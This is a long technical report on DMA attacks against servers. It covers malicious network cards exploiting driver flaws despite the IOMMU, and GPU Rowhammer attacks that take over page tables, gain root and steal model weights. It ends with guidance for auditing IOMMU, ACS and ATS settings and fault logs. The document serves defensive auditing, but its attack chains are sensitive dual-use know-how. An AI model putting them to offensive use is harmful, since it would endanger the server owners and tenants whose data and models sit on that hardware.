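Another tool, D-KASAN, checks a running system for kernel data that happens to share a page with memory a device can access. In one test, a computer downloaded a large software project and compiled it while handling light network traffic. Kernel data, including network and file system records, repeatedly ended up on pages that a device could access.

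### From an exposed pointer to control of the kernel

To make the kernel run an attacker's code, a malicious card needs write access to a function pointer, the kernel's own address for a buffer the card has filled, and enough time to make the change before the kernel uses the pointer. Linux often provided the time:

- Some drivers, including Intel's for 40-gigabit cards, prepared the packet's record before unmapping the buffer. The card could then overwrite the record.
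- Other drivers unmapped the buffer first, but in lazy mode the old translation still worked for a while.
- Even in strict mode, two neighbouring receive buffers often share a page, so the card can reach the record through the other buffer's address. SPADE found 344 calls with this problem.

The kernel's address for the buffer was harder to get, because a device has only I/O virtual addresses. But a server performs nearly the same steps each time it starts, so a driver tends to receive the same physical pages, which an attacker could learn from an identical server. In a test that restarted a machine 256 times, many of the ConnectX driver's pages were the same in more than half of the restarts with Linux 5.0 and in more than 95% with Linux 4.15. A correct guess was more likely with the older driver because it reserved 2 GB per network port on a 32-core machine, compared with 64 MB for the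 newer one.

The researchers used this method to run their own code in the kernel of a 28-core Dell server with the IOMMU on. A second computer, connected over FireWire and using the same IOMMU page tables as the real network card, stood in for a card with malicious firmware. The test is good evidence that the kernel was vulnerable, but it did not include taking over a real card. Newer processors can check that jumps and returns go to legitimate addresses, which would block the last step of the attack if the kernel uses the feature.

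Another attack in the paper threatens model weights more directly and doesn't require running any code. If a server forwards packets between networks, a malicious card can deliver a packet and then change the packet's record to list other pages of memory as part of it. When Linux forwards the packet, the driver maps those pages so that the card can read them. The card could read any page in the system this way, including weights in the page cache, and the IOMMU would allow every request. Linux servers normally have forwarding off, but software that runs containers often turns it on. Owners who don't need forwarding should check that it is off.

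### Values that change after the driver has written or checked them

Even if shared pages hold no other data, a malicious card can still change the shared values themselves. Suppose a driver reads a packet's length from shared memory, checks that it is no more than 2,048 bytes, and then reads it again to copy the packet. The card can supply 1,500 for the check and 60,000 for the copy, making the driver write far beyond the end of its buffer. To prevent this, the driver should read the length once into private memory, then check and use that saved value.

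Earlier work searched for such mistakes in source code. *Static Detection of Unsafe DMA Accesses in Device Drivers* reports 284 unsafe accesses in Linux 5.6, of which 121 could cause a buffer overflow. But a program that only reads source code has trouble following a value from a driver into other parts of the kernel.

*Dynamic Detection of Vulnerable DMA Race Conditions* (Johannesmeyer, Isemann and colleagues, 2025) takes the other approach with DMARacer, a tool that monitors a running kernel. It records each use of shared memory and tracks whether suspect values reach a dangerous operation, such as choosing where the kernel writes. The researchers assumed an ideal IOMMU that protects individual bytes, so none of their results depend on a device reaching data next to the shared memory.

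DMARacer found 817 faulty accesses in Linux 6.5.8. Of these, 576 break the rules about when the CPU may touch a buffer it has given to a device. The researchers consider them mainly a reliability problem and very hard to exploit. A single mistake in VMware's virtual network driver caused hundreds of them. The other 241 accesses involve memory that the driver and device can both use at any time, and they led to 344 potentially dangerous operations. In 312 of those operations, the device could influence the address the kernel writes to.

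About 99% of the dangerous operations came from values that the kernel had written to shared memory and later used without checking, and very few came from values that changed between a check and a use. An attacker also has much longer to change a value that the kernel wrote at startup than one it checked a microsecond ago.

The most widespread example is in the DMA pool, a part of Linux that supplies small shared buffers to many drivers. It keeps a list of free buffers, each of which contains the address of the next. A malicious device can replace one of these addresses. The pool later gives the false address to the driver as if it were the address of a free buffer, and the driver writes its data there. The IOMMU can't block this, because the write comes from the CPU.

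The researchers checked 56 of the dangerous operations by hand and found that 9% were false alarms. Coverage is a bigger limitation. The tool needs a working device, so the researchers used 147 emulated ones, which exercised only 68 of the 1,631 places where Linux maps memory for devices. Of those 68 places, 37 had at least one fault. The paper lists no faulty drivers for ConnectX cards or NVIDIA GPUs, but there is no sign that the researchers tested those drivers.

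These faults may take years to remove. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, answered the researchers' report by saying that "we trust the hardware pretty implicitly" and that Linux was mostly not designed to distrust it.

### Flipping bits with permitted requests

Hardening drivers doesn't prevent Rowhammer attacks from a PCIe card. In Thunderhammer, Dumitru and colleagues used such a card to flip bits in memory rows next to the ones it accessed. With older DDR3 memory, an ordinary attack card could do this by sending a request every 117 nanoseconds.

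DDR4 memory was harder to attack because it detects frequently accessed rows and refreshes their neighbours. An attacker has to access many rows at once to overwhelm this defence, at least eight on the module tested. The ordinary card failed, first because its requests were too slow and then, after the researchers made them faster, because the memory controller reordered them to open fewer rows. The researchers succeeded in flipping bits after they changed the card's circuits to time each request to suit the target's memory controller.

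The researchers repeated the test with the IOMMU on, and about 80% of the known flips occurred again. But they made this test easy by writing a driver for the target computer that gave the card exactly those rows whose neighbours they already knew to be weak. A real malicious card would have to use whatever buffers it received, without knowing where they were in the memory chips. The researchers also didn't use the flips to take control of the computer or alter a chosen value.

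All three test machines were desktops, the newest with a processor from 2017. Intel's server processors can answer a device's requests from the CPU's cache, so repeated reads may never reach the memory chips. The researchers expect that an attacker could work around this, but they haven't tried. Servers normally have error-correcting memory, which repairs some bit flips, and DDR5 refreshes its rows twice as often as DDR4. The risk to a current GPU server is therefore probably low. However, faster PCIe links let a device send requests more often, which raises the risk.

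An attacker may be able to flip bits without controlling a card. Dumitru and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Throwhammer, that did this with RDMA requests, mostly on older memory. Owners should watch the server's count of corrected memory errors and investigate any sudden rise. Manufacturers could also limit how many requests a device may send each second. This needn't reduce bandwidth, because the device could move the same data in fewer, larger requests.

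### Timing leaks through a shared IOTLB

The timing attack by Tiemann and colleagues also uses only permitted requests. In their tests, a read took about 325 to 425 nanoseconds longer when its translation wasn't in the IOTLB. Their FPGA card filled the IOTLB by reading about 118 pages of its own, waited, and then timed reads of the same pages. Slow reads meant that another device had pushed out some of the card's translations.

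The researchers put the card behind the same IOMMU as an NVIDIA Tesla T4 that ran a database. The card could detect that the GPU was handling a query and roughly how long it took. But queries that returned no rows, one row and 409,600 rows left similar traces, apart from their length. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had kernel access and could clear the IOTLB before each measurement. Without that access, the card's best sets of pages pushed out a chosen translation only 82% of the time, compared with 100% with it.

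An attacker might use this method to detect when a GPU loads data from host memory. Two cooperating devices could also pass information secretly through the IOTLB. A cloud provider can prevent both uses by putting different customers' devices behind different IOMMUs.

### What to ask a driver's author

A server's owner can't fix these flaws with a boot setting, but can ask the driver's developer how the driver would handle malicious firmware.

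| Question | Good answer |
|---|---|
| What else is on the pages that the device can reach? | Nothing, because the buffers have pages of their own |
| Does the driver keep pointers or its own records in shared memory? | No, it keeps them in private memory and shares only what the device needs |
| How does it handle lengths and positions that the device supplies? | It copies each value once, then checks and uses the copy |
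| When does it process incoming data? | After unmapping the buffer, with no other mapping of the same page |
| What happens if the device never reports that it has finished? | The driver resets the device after a time limit and doesn't reuse the pages until it has lost access |
| How has the author tested the driver? | With a simulated device that sends false values, and with tools such as SPADE, D-KASAN or DMARacer |

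Few drivers will meet all of these standards, partly because Linux's own networking code breaks some of them. The standards matter most for network cards and DPUs, whose firmware attackers may be able to reach over the network. They also matter for GPUs, because flaws in NVIDIA's driver have let attackers get from the GPU to the CPU. GPU drivers may be harder to fix. When Markettos and colleagues recorded the memory addresses that different devices used, the network card kept returning to a few small areas, while the GPU used small blocks scattered over much of memory. Copying data through a fixed pool of buffers therefore suits a network card better than a GPU.

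All three tools are public, so an owner with kernel developers can run them on any driver whose source code is available. DMARacer makes the kernel about five times slower, so it should be run on a test machine. The owner should also stop Linux from loading drivers for hardware the server doesn't have, so a malicious device has fewer weak drivers to exploit. If the author of a necessary driver can't answer these questions, the owner should assume that the device's firmware could take control of the server even with the IOMMU on.

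## GPUs taken over by an ordinary program

An attacker can use a GPU to attack its server without replacing the GPU's firmware. In three attacks published in 2026, a CUDA program without administrator rights gained control of an NVIDIA GPU's page tables and then used the GPU to attack the CPU. GDDRHammer and GeForge reach host memory only if the IOMMU is off, while GPUBreach works with it on.

All three flip bits with Rowhammer, as the Thunderhammer card did in host memory. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar caused the first known flips in an NVIDIA GPU's memory. They found eight on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, and used them to reduce the accuracy of a neural network on the same GPU. The 2026 attacks target page tables instead, where one flip in the right place is enough to take over the GPU.

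### How one flipped bit gives control of the GPU

A GPU has page tables separate from those of the CPU and the IOMMU. They translate the virtual addresses that a CUDA program uses and confine the program to its own memory. NVIDIA's driver keeps these tables in the GPU's memory, in the same chips as the programs' data. Each entry contains a page number and a two-bit field that indicates whether the page is in GPU memory or host memory.

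The driver normally stores page tables well away from program data, but each attack brings the two close together. The program can then hammer its own data until a bit flips in one of its page-table entries. If the changed entry points to memory that holds page-table entries, the program can write those entries. It can then read and change everything in the GPU's memory, including the weights of a model that another user is running.

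The program can also change the two-bit field so that the GPU sends its reads and writes to host memory over PCIe. Without an IOMMU, the entry holds a physical page number, so the program can choose any page in the server's memory. When the IOMMU translates addresses, the GPU sends an I/O virtual address and can reach only the pages that the driver has mapped for it.

### GDDRHammer: all of host memory in about a minute

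In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues attacked a machine with an AMD EPYC server processor and an RTX A6000. A victim program stored a secret in host memory, and the attacking program used the GPU to read and overwrite it. Over 100 trials, the attack took 63.2 seconds on average to flip the bit and gain access to all of the CPU's memory. The victim program printed the secret's address, whereas a real attacker would have to search for it.

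The 63.2 seconds don't include the earlier search for a suitable bit. Only 9.2% of the flips were usable, because the flip has to change the right part of an entry and be far enough from the attacker's own data. The vulnerable cards surveyed averaged 4.65 flips an hour. At that rate, finding a usable flip would take a little over two hours.

Their survey covered 25 cards from two generations, all with Samsung memory:

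| Card | Memory, according to the paper | Cards tested | Cards with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 (Ampere generation) | GDDR6 | 17 | 16 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | GDDR6X | 8 | 0 |

The 16 vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte, so a test of one card is a poor guide to another of the same model. Hu and colleagues don't know why the Ada cards resisted, because the manufacturers keep the memory's defences secret. Somebody may still find a method that works on them.

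Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) says the attack needs the IOMMU to be off, and describes this as the default firmware setting. The attack should also work with the IOMMU in passthrough mode.

### GeForge: a forged page table

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues changed an entry one level higher, in a page directory, which records where the page tables are. After the flip, the entry points to an ordinary data page that the attacker has filled with forged entries. The GPU then uses this page as a page table, so one flip gives the attacker control of a whole table.

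GeForge also made the attack easier to repeat. Earlier methods relied on a large buffer always starting at the same physical address, but that address changes with the operating system, driver and CPU. GeForge identifies pages while it runs by finding which addresses compete for the same part of the GPU's cache.

GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on a GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop graphics card, and 202 on an RTX A6000, according to Schneier on Security. The attack can gain administrator rights, but Wan and colleagues list the absence of an IOMMU as a condition for reaching host memory. It can read and write GPU memory without meeting that condition, so model weights stored there would remain exposed even with the IOMMU turned on.

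### GPUBreach: administrator rights with the IOMMU on

*GPUBreach* used a workstation with an AMD Ryzen processor, an RTX A6000 and the IOMMU enabled. A search of six memory banks took about 21 hours and found 34 bit flips, nine of them usable. Taking over the GPU's page tables then took 17 seconds on average.

At that point, the IOMMU limited the GPU to the host memory that NVIDIA's driver had mapped for it. This memory includes a queue of messages from the GPU System Processor, a small processor inside the GPU that runs NVIDIA's management firmware. Each message includes a count of its pieces. The driver copies the pieces into a private buffer with room for 16, but it didn't check the count against that limit.

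The attackers used the GPU to replace a genuine message with one that was too long. The driver copied the long message past the end of the buffer and over its own control data, which included an address that the driver later wrote to. This let the attackers change four bytes anywhere in the kernel's memory, which was enough to give their own program administrator rights.

The IOMMU worked correctly throughout. As in the Thunderclap attacks, every request from the device went to a permitted page, and the CPU wrote to the wrong place. Normally only NVIDIA's own firmware and hardware write to these shared buffers, which may explain why the driver's developers left out the checks. The researchers found dozens of similar omissions by reading the code. In some cases the check existed only in debugging versions of the driver, so customers never received it.

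The attack has two practical limits. The researchers assumed that an attacker could learn the kernel's addresses by some other method. The attack also corrupts the message queue, so the GPU needs a reset afterwards. An unexplained GPU driver crash is therefore worth investigating, although the attacker may already have administrator rights by then.

The researchers confirmed the driver attack on versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. It also worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server GPU, though they had to simulate the bit flips on both because they observed no real ones. They say the attack doesn't depend on the GPU model. An attacker who took over a Rowhammer-resistant GPU in another way might therefore be able to use the same flaws.

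### What the attackers took from GPU memory

*GPUBreach* also reports stealing model weights from a language model server that shared the GPU with the attacker. The researchers tested models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families, each with about 16 GB of parameters. Copying the data out took about 1.5 minutes. They then spent about 15 minutes calculating simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, and comparing them with those of known models.

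The statistics identified the right family for every model, including fine-tuned versions. The researchers stole the weights but left rebuilding a working model from them to future work. If the model's structure is public, putting the weights back in order may be easier than stealing them.

In another experiment, the researchers changed one branch instruction in the GPU-memory copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%. Checking the weights against a known hash would not detect this attack, which changes only the code that uses them.

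### GPUThor: getting past error correction

GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach all need error correction (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can repair errors. According to Hu and colleagues, it is off by default on GDDR6 cards because it takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by 3% to 10%. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rent out such cards with ECC off.

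The ECC on these cards corrects one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detects two, but it can miss three. Earlier attacks caused too few flips for several to land in the same 16 bytes. In August 2026, three of the GPUBreach researchers and a colleague overcame this limit with *GPUThor*. Its hammering pattern caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 with ECC off, compared with 758 for GDDRHammer.

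With ECC on, the researchers hammered four memory banks of the same card and found 94 double errors and one triple error. Each kind led to a different attack:

- **Triple error:** The ECC hardware treated it as a single error, "repaired" the wrong bit and let the program continue. The researchers then used GPUBreach's attack on the driver to gain administrator rights with the IOMMU on.
- **Double error:** The GPU detected the error, but took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program. This was long enough to change the kernel's memory directly if the IOMMU was off, but too short to use GPUBreach's driver attack as it stands.

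ECC still makes the attacks much slower. With ECC off, finding a usable bit flip took less than a minute on each of the four card models tested. With ECC on, finding the usable errors without triggering the GPU's repair mechanism took about four days. The attack that works despite the IOMMU also depended on one triple error in four banks, so it may take much longer on another card.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained administrator rights with ECC enabled on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The GPUThor paper demonstrates this only for the A6000. The researchers used the other three cards through a cloud provider that didn't let them turn on ECC.

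An attacker who only wants to cause damage has an easier task. On the A6000, double errors crashed the GPU about once an hour. After 18 hours, the card had recorded nine of these errors in one memory bank and marked itself as eligible for replacement.

### Why frontier training servers are less exposed

Nobody has publicly demonstrated these flips on the data-centre GPUs used for frontier training, which use HBM instead of GDDR6. GPUThor reports no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards, GDDR6X cards or HBM cards it tested. The demonstrated risk is therefore to organisations that run models on Ampere cards with GDDR6.

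GPUs with HBM may turn out to be vulnerable to Rowhammer. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found the effect in HBM2 chips, and NVIDIA's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that may be affected. HBM3 chips have built-in ECC, but the GPUThor paper warns that several bit flips close together could still defeat it.

### What NVIDIA has advised and fixed

In July 2025, NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by recommending system-level ECC. According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*, administrators can turn it on with `nvidia-smi -e 1` and check it with `nvidia-smi -q`. NVIDIA gave the GDDRHammer researchers the same advice.

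The GPUBreach team reported its attack to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA said it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid the researchers a $600 reward.

NVIDIA learned of GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and published a new notice on 21 August. OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access* summarises the advice, which is to turn on ECC and IOMMU isolation, monitor memory errors and restrict untrusted programs. The IOMMU advice conflicts with NVIDIA's software for DGX servers, which selects passthrough mode. These attacks did not use the HBM cards found in DGX servers, but an owner who copies the DGX settings to a GDDR6 server loses the IOMMU protection that NVIDIA now recommends.

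The Open Science Grid, a network that shares computing power among researchers, words the advice more carefully in its notice, OSG (2026). It tells administrators to verify that the IOMMU is "actively enforcing DMA isolation", starting with shared GPUs and GDDR6 cards, and warns that a driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem.

NVIDIA doesn't appear to have named a driver version that adds the missing checks that GPUBreach exploits, so owners should ask NVIDIA for one. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported in September that GPUThor had no CVE number and no patch. The code for GPUBreach is already public, and The Next Web gave 15 November as the release date for GPUThor's, so owners should assume that attackers have both.

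### What each defence would have prevented

| Defence | Theft or tampering in GPU memory | Takeover of the CPU |
|---|---|---|
| IOMMU in translated mode | prevents none of it | stops GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUThor's double-error attack |
| Error correction | stops GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach | stops the same three |
| Driver checks on values from the GPU | prevent none of it | stop GPUBreach and GPUThor's triple-error attack, if the IOMMU is on |

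The IOMMU and the driver checks are effective only together. If the IOMMU is on but the driver lacks the checks, an attacker who has taken over the GPU with GDDRHammer's method can then exploit the driver with GPUBreach's. If the IOMMU is off, the attacker can use the GPU to write to the kernel directly, without exploiting the driver, so the checks don't help.

ECC is the only defence in the table that protects weights in GPU memory, so it should be on for any GDDR6 card that holds a valuable model. The GPU also counts the errors it repairs, which can reveal an attack. However, GPUThor found that the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, so a steady count doesn't prove that an attack has ended.

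NVIDIA could also change the driver to keep page tables permanently apart from program data, as GPUBreach suggests. This would make the GPU much harder to take over, and so protect both the weights and the CPU. Until then, the safest policy for a vulnerable card is not to run other people's programs on it while it holds valuable weights.

When customers must share a server, containers don't stop the driver attack, because they all use the host's kernel and its NVIDIA driver. Assigning each GPU to one virtual machine should limit the damage. The driver then runs inside the virtual machine, so an attacker who exploits it gains control of that virtual machine's kernel, while the IOMMU blocks the GPU from accessing the host's memory. The server's owner should also keep the isolation settings on in the PCIe switches.

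## Auditing a finished server

An auditor needs evidence of how the running server behaves, because a kernel update, a tuning script or a faulty firmware table can override the settings in a firmware menu or configuration file. The most useful result of an audit is a table of the memory each device could reach if an attacker controlled it.

### Records from the kernel

On an Intel server, a boot log line that begins "ACPI: DMAR" shows only that the firmware supplied a table of IOMMUs. Linux prints "DMAR: IOMMU enabled" while reading the boot parameter `intel_iommu=on`, before it has started any IOMMU, so this message does not confirm that one is running. A line that ends "Not attempting DMA translation" means the kernel has skipped an IOMMU, so the devices behind it are unrestricted.

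The log also lists the memory that the firmware reserves for devices. *x86 IOMMU Support*, in the Linux kernel documentation, includes a sample log with two reserved regions, one of 12 KB and one of 10 MB. If a region covers gigabytes, the auditor should ask the manufacturer why.

Each IOMMU group's `type` file is better evidence of the group's mode than the boot log, because an administrator can change the mode after startup. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the file gives the type of the group's default domain. A device assigned to a virtual machine uses that machine's IOMMU tables instead, so the file doesn't describe the device's current memory access.

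Group membership shows Linux's assessment of which devices it can isolate. This assessment may be out of date, so the auditor should compare it with the switch registers. For each port, `lspci` prints an `ACSCap` line listing the ACS features the port supports and an `ACSCtl` line listing the ones that are enabled. In *Error DMAR*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user confused the two lines and concluded that ACS couldn't be turned off.

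NVIDIA and AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* both tell administrators to search this output for `SrcValid+`. That flag shows only that source validation is on. To check isolation, the auditor also needs to see `ReqRedir+`, `CmpltRedir+` and `UpstreamFwd+` on every port between the device and the CPU.

All these records come from the kernel, so an attacker who has taken over the kernel can falsify them. It is safer to collect them soon after a restart with measured boot.

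### Reading the IOMMU's own tables

Some kernels can also print the IOMMU's registers and tables through debugfs, a file system for debugging. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *debugfs intel iommu* (2023), the status register (`GSTS`) is `c7000000`. A first digit of 8 or higher means translation hardware is on, and the second digit, 7, includes the bit showing that interrupt remapping is on. A server in passthrough mode can have the same value, because passthrough is set in each device's table entry.

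The auditor therefore has to read those entries. In Intel's older table format, the context entry's last digit is normally 1 for translation, 5 for translation with ATS allowed and 9 for passthrough. Recent Xeon servers normally use a newer format with an entry for each process number. The third digit from the end of that entry is 1 for passthrough and usually 0 for translation.

The Linux kernel document *debugfs amd iommu* (2025) describes similar files for AMD servers. Its sample entry ends in `603`, where the 6 indicates a three-level page table. A 0 in that position usually means passthrough.

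Production kernels often lack these files. The auditor can start a debugging kernel on a test server of the same model, with the same boot parameters and firmware settings.

CHIPSEC, an open-source tool for checking firmware and hardware protections, can display the IOMMU's configuration. Its documentation lists no test for DMA attacks while the firmware is running, so a clean report doesn't cover startup. The documentation also warns against installing CHIPSEC on production machines, because its driver gives ordinary programs access to physical memory (CHIPSEC). The tool can also run from the UEFI shell, before the operating system starts. Displaying the IOMMU's registers there should reveal firmware that reports protection without turning it on.

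Some firmware logs the memory ranges it protects from DMA during early boot. Dasharo's *Early Boot DMA Protection*, a test procedure for coreboot-based firmware, checks for these log lines. The two ranges in its example cover about 34 GB. An auditor can compare the total logged on a server with its installed memory, but the lines don't show whether protection lasted until Linux took over.

### Tools that test for speed

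`rdma_topo` checks whether a server's PCIe settings suit GPUDirect RDMA. Gunthorpe, in *kernel-boot*, explains that its `check` command compares the live ACS settings with the required ones. Those requirements depend on the type of server, as the source code of NVIDIA's *rdma topo* (2025) shows:

| Server | What the tool accepts |
|---|---|
| Bare metal, GPU and network card under one ConnectX switch | ACS isolation settings off, no ATS, and both devices in one IOMMU group or in none |
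| Virtual machines on the same hardware | ACS isolation settings on, direct translated on for the card, ATS available, separate groups |
| Grace Blackwell with Data Direct | NVIDIA's one-way ACS settings, and both devices in one group |

The first row means a server with its IOMMU off can pass every check. The tool doesn't inspect the group's mode.

Unless the administrator specifies the type of server, the tool infers it from whether the network cards offer ATS. If a cloud provider has turned ATS off because it doesn't trust the cards' firmware, the tool will misclassify the provider's virtualised server as bare metal. It will then report the isolation settings as errors, and an administrator who changes them to clear the errors will remove the separation between tenants.

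According to a comment in the code, NVIDIA turns off source validation at the Grace root port so that Linux puts everything below the port in one IOMMU group, and to avoid kernel bugs in handling unusual ACS settings. On older kernels, the tool can change ACS after startup, but the GPU driver then needs `NVreg_GrdmaPciTopoCheckOverride=1`, which disables its safety checks. According to a warning in the code, an ordinary program could then trigger hardware failures. An auditor who finds that option set should not rely on the listed groups.

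`gdscheck` tests whether a server is ready for GPUDirect Storage. In the forum thread *GPUDirectStorage cuFileWrite() error with RTX A4000*, its output included "Found ACS enabled for switch" and "IOMMU: disabled". The user treated ACS as the problem and turned it off, which didn't fix the error. For a security auditor, the disabled IOMMU is the greater concern.

### What a fault record contains

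When the IOMMU blocks a request, it normally stores a record, which Linux copies to the kernel log. This example comes from *Error DMAR*, whose author was training an image model on an Intel machine with three GeForce GPUs:

| Part | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | `DMA Write` | the device tried to write |
| Requester ID | `18:00.0` | probably one of the GPUs |
| Address | `8f139000` | the page it asked for |
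| Reason | `05` | the page tables gave no write permission |

AMD's records contain the domain and a set of flags instead of a reason code. The sample in the kernel documentation has flags of `0x0000`, which means a read of an unmapped page, while a write would have `0x0020`. Neither manufacturer's records include the data or the program involved. If source validation is off, a device may have forged the requester ID.

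The log can also be incomplete. Linux limits these messages to about ten every five seconds, and in the GeForce example it suppressed 20,595 of them in less than five seconds. The hardware also has a limited number of slots for fault records, and FreeBSD's *intel_fault.c* prints "Fault Overflow" when they run out. A compromised device might therefore hide a few revealing faults in a flood of harmless ones, so the auditor should treat a suppression notice or a "Fault Overflow" message as a sign that evidence is missing.

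### Telling bugs from attacks

Most faults probably come from bugs. In one case, a laptop's solid-state drive sometimes tried to write to address 0 when the machine woke from sleep. Lu (2026), in *Linux error*, explained that the kernel hadn't given the drive permission to write there, and thought a bug in the IOMMU driver was unlikely. The drive had probably started using an address before its own driver had set it.

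The GeForce faults appeared only when the training job used two or more GPUs. Another forum user suspected ACS, which can redirect writes between GPUs through the IOMMU. The original poster had found that other people stopped such fault messages with `intel_iommu=off`, but needed the IOMMU on. If an auditor finds that parameter on a GPU server, somebody may have added it to stop similar messages.

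| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Address 0, or the same few addresses, after a reset or wake-up | driver or device bug | update both and report it |
| A burst when GPUs start exchanging data | peer-to-peer traffic without a mapping | check the GPU driver and ACS settings |
| Addresses that rise steadily or cover much of memory | a device searching memory | take the server out of service |
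| Requests from a device that no driver uses | leftover activity from startup, or altered firmware | identify the device and turn off its port |
| Translation requests from a device that may not use ATS (Intel code 0Dh, or 44h in the newer format) | a mismatch in settings, or altered firmware | compare the device's ATS status with the IOMMU's |
| A requester ID that belongs to no known device | a faulty controller, or a forged ID | check source validation on the port |

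Faults that begin after a driver update suggest a problem with the driver. If only one of a hundred identical servers has faults, the auditor should examine that server's devices and firmware.

### Attacks that leave no fault record

The IOMMU records a fault only when it blocks a request, so it records nothing when a device misuses a page its driver mapped, marks a request as already translated, or reaches a GPU directly through a switch.

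An empty IOMMU fault log is weak evidence that no DMA attack has occurred if translation is on, and almost worthless in passthrough mode. An authorised test with an FPGA card can at least confirm that the IOMMU records blocked requests. The server should send its logs to another machine, because an attacker who controls the kernel can delete local copies.

### Working out what each device can reach

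Suppose a bare-metal training server has 2 TB of host memory and eight GPUs, each sharing a PCIe switch with one network card. The management controller is behind its own root port. Every IOMMU group's type is `identity`, the switch ports show `ReqRedir-`, and ATS is off.

The auditor can run `nvidia-smi topo -m` to see which devices share a PCIe switch, since it marks such pairs `PIX`. The HPC Advisory Council's *PCI Switch, CPU and GPU Direct server topology* shows an example in which one network card shares a switch with four GPUs. If that card were compromised, it would have a direct route to all four.

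The table applies to a server whose GPUs expose all their memory through their memory windows, whose CPU forwards requests between root ports, and whose IOMMU translates addresses in strict mode.

| Settings | Compromised network card | Compromised GPU | Compromised management controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passthrough, ACS off (as found) | all host memory, all eight GPUs | all host memory, all network cards, the other GPUs | all host memory, all eight GPUs |
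| Passthrough, ACS on | the same | the same | the same |
| Translated, ACS off | its mapped host buffers, all memory of the GPU under its switch | its mapped host buffers, the card under its switch, the other GPUs over NVLink | its mapped pages and reserved regions |
| Translated, ACS on | its mapped host buffers, registered GPU buffers | its mapped host buffers, the other GPUs over NVLink | its mapped pages and reserved regions |
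| Translated, ACS on, ATS allowed for network cards | all host memory, all eight GPUs | its mapped host buffers, the other GPUs over NVLink | its mapped pages and reserved regions |

Turning on ACS alone does not change what the devices can reach. This configuration is easy to mistake for a safe one because the switch settings and IOMMU groups both look correct.

Turning on IOMMU translation makes the biggest difference, but a network card can still read everything on the GPU under the same switch until ACS is also on. Allowing ATS for the network cards undoes both improvements if a card's firmware is malicious.

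The table covers only memory that a device can reach with its own requests. A compromised GPU may still take over the CPU through a flaw in NVIDIA's driver, as GPUBreach did. The management controller can also change startup settings or use its remote keyboard.

### The same hardware with several tenants

Now suppose the server runs eight virtual machines, each with 240 GB of memory, one GPU and one network card. `ReqRedir-` was a reasonable choice for speed on the bare-metal server, but here it is a serious failure because it weakens the isolation between tenants.

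With ACS on and ATS off, a compromised card can reach its own tenant's 240 GB of memory and GPU, but if ATS is allowed, it can reach the memory of all eight tenants. For virtual machines, `rdma_topo` accepts only the configuration that allows ATS, so a passing result means the server is set up for speed and its tenants have to trust the cards' firmware.

The auditor still has to check the `type` files of devices that the host keeps for itself, such as the storage DPU.

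### How a correct server drifts

An audit describes a server only as it was that day, because later firmware and kernel updates can change its DMA protection. A firmware update can reset the IOMMU setting or supply a different table of devices. In May 2026, a routine update in the Linux kernel stable tree (*kernel/linux.git/drivers/iommu/intel, branch v6.6.144*, 2026) turned off DMA remapping for the graphics processor in Intel's old Q35 chipset, which no current GPU server has.

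Manual changes are harder to find. An administrator who clears ACS to fix a slow transfer may leave no trace in the configuration files, and the change may disappear at the next restart, so the auditor should collect the records before and after a restart. If they differ, a person or program has been changing the live settings.

The boot parameter that `rdma_topo` generates identifies each port by its PCI address. Adding or replacing hardware can change the bus numbers, so an old parameter may apply to the wrong port or to none. NVIDIA has also changed its ACS recommendations for Grace Blackwell, so a server configured from an earlier version of the guide may now fail the check.

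The owner should save a baseline of firmware versions, boot parameters, group types and members, reserved regions, and the ACS and ATS status of every device. The tool's `dump` command saves much of the PCIe data to a file that `check` can later read on another machine. `check` returns an error code when it fails, so a monitoring system can run it after every restart, but group types need a separate check.

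### What to ask a cloud provider

A customer inside a virtual machine can't see most of this evidence. The guest's list of PCIe devices may show a virtual layout, and its boot log covers only the guest's kernel.

In the H100 tests from Yan's Linux Plumbers Conference talk, a virtual machine reached full network speed only with ATS. A customer who gets close to full speed on similar hardware is therefore probably using ATS and relying on the network card's firmware for isolation.

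To be more certain, the customer has to ask the provider for records from a host of the same model, with dates and software versions.

| What to ask for | An answer that isn't enough |
|---|---|
| The mode of every device the host keeps, including DPUs and the management controller | "The IOMMU is enabled" |
| ACS settings for every switch port, and the devices that may use ATS | a list of IOMMU groups |
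| How the provider verifies the firmware of network cards and GPUs between customers | "We reset the devices" |
| Results of an FPGA card test, including the memory ranges tried and the faults recorded | a failed scan with no control test |
| How often the provider repeats these checks, and who sees the fault logs | a certificate from the year the server was installed |

A provider may refuse to share host details with every customer. An independent auditor's report would be a reasonable substitute if it names the server model and covers each of these points. A customer who rents a bare-metal server can run most of the checks without help, but still needs evidence from the provider for any DPU or management controller that the provider controls.
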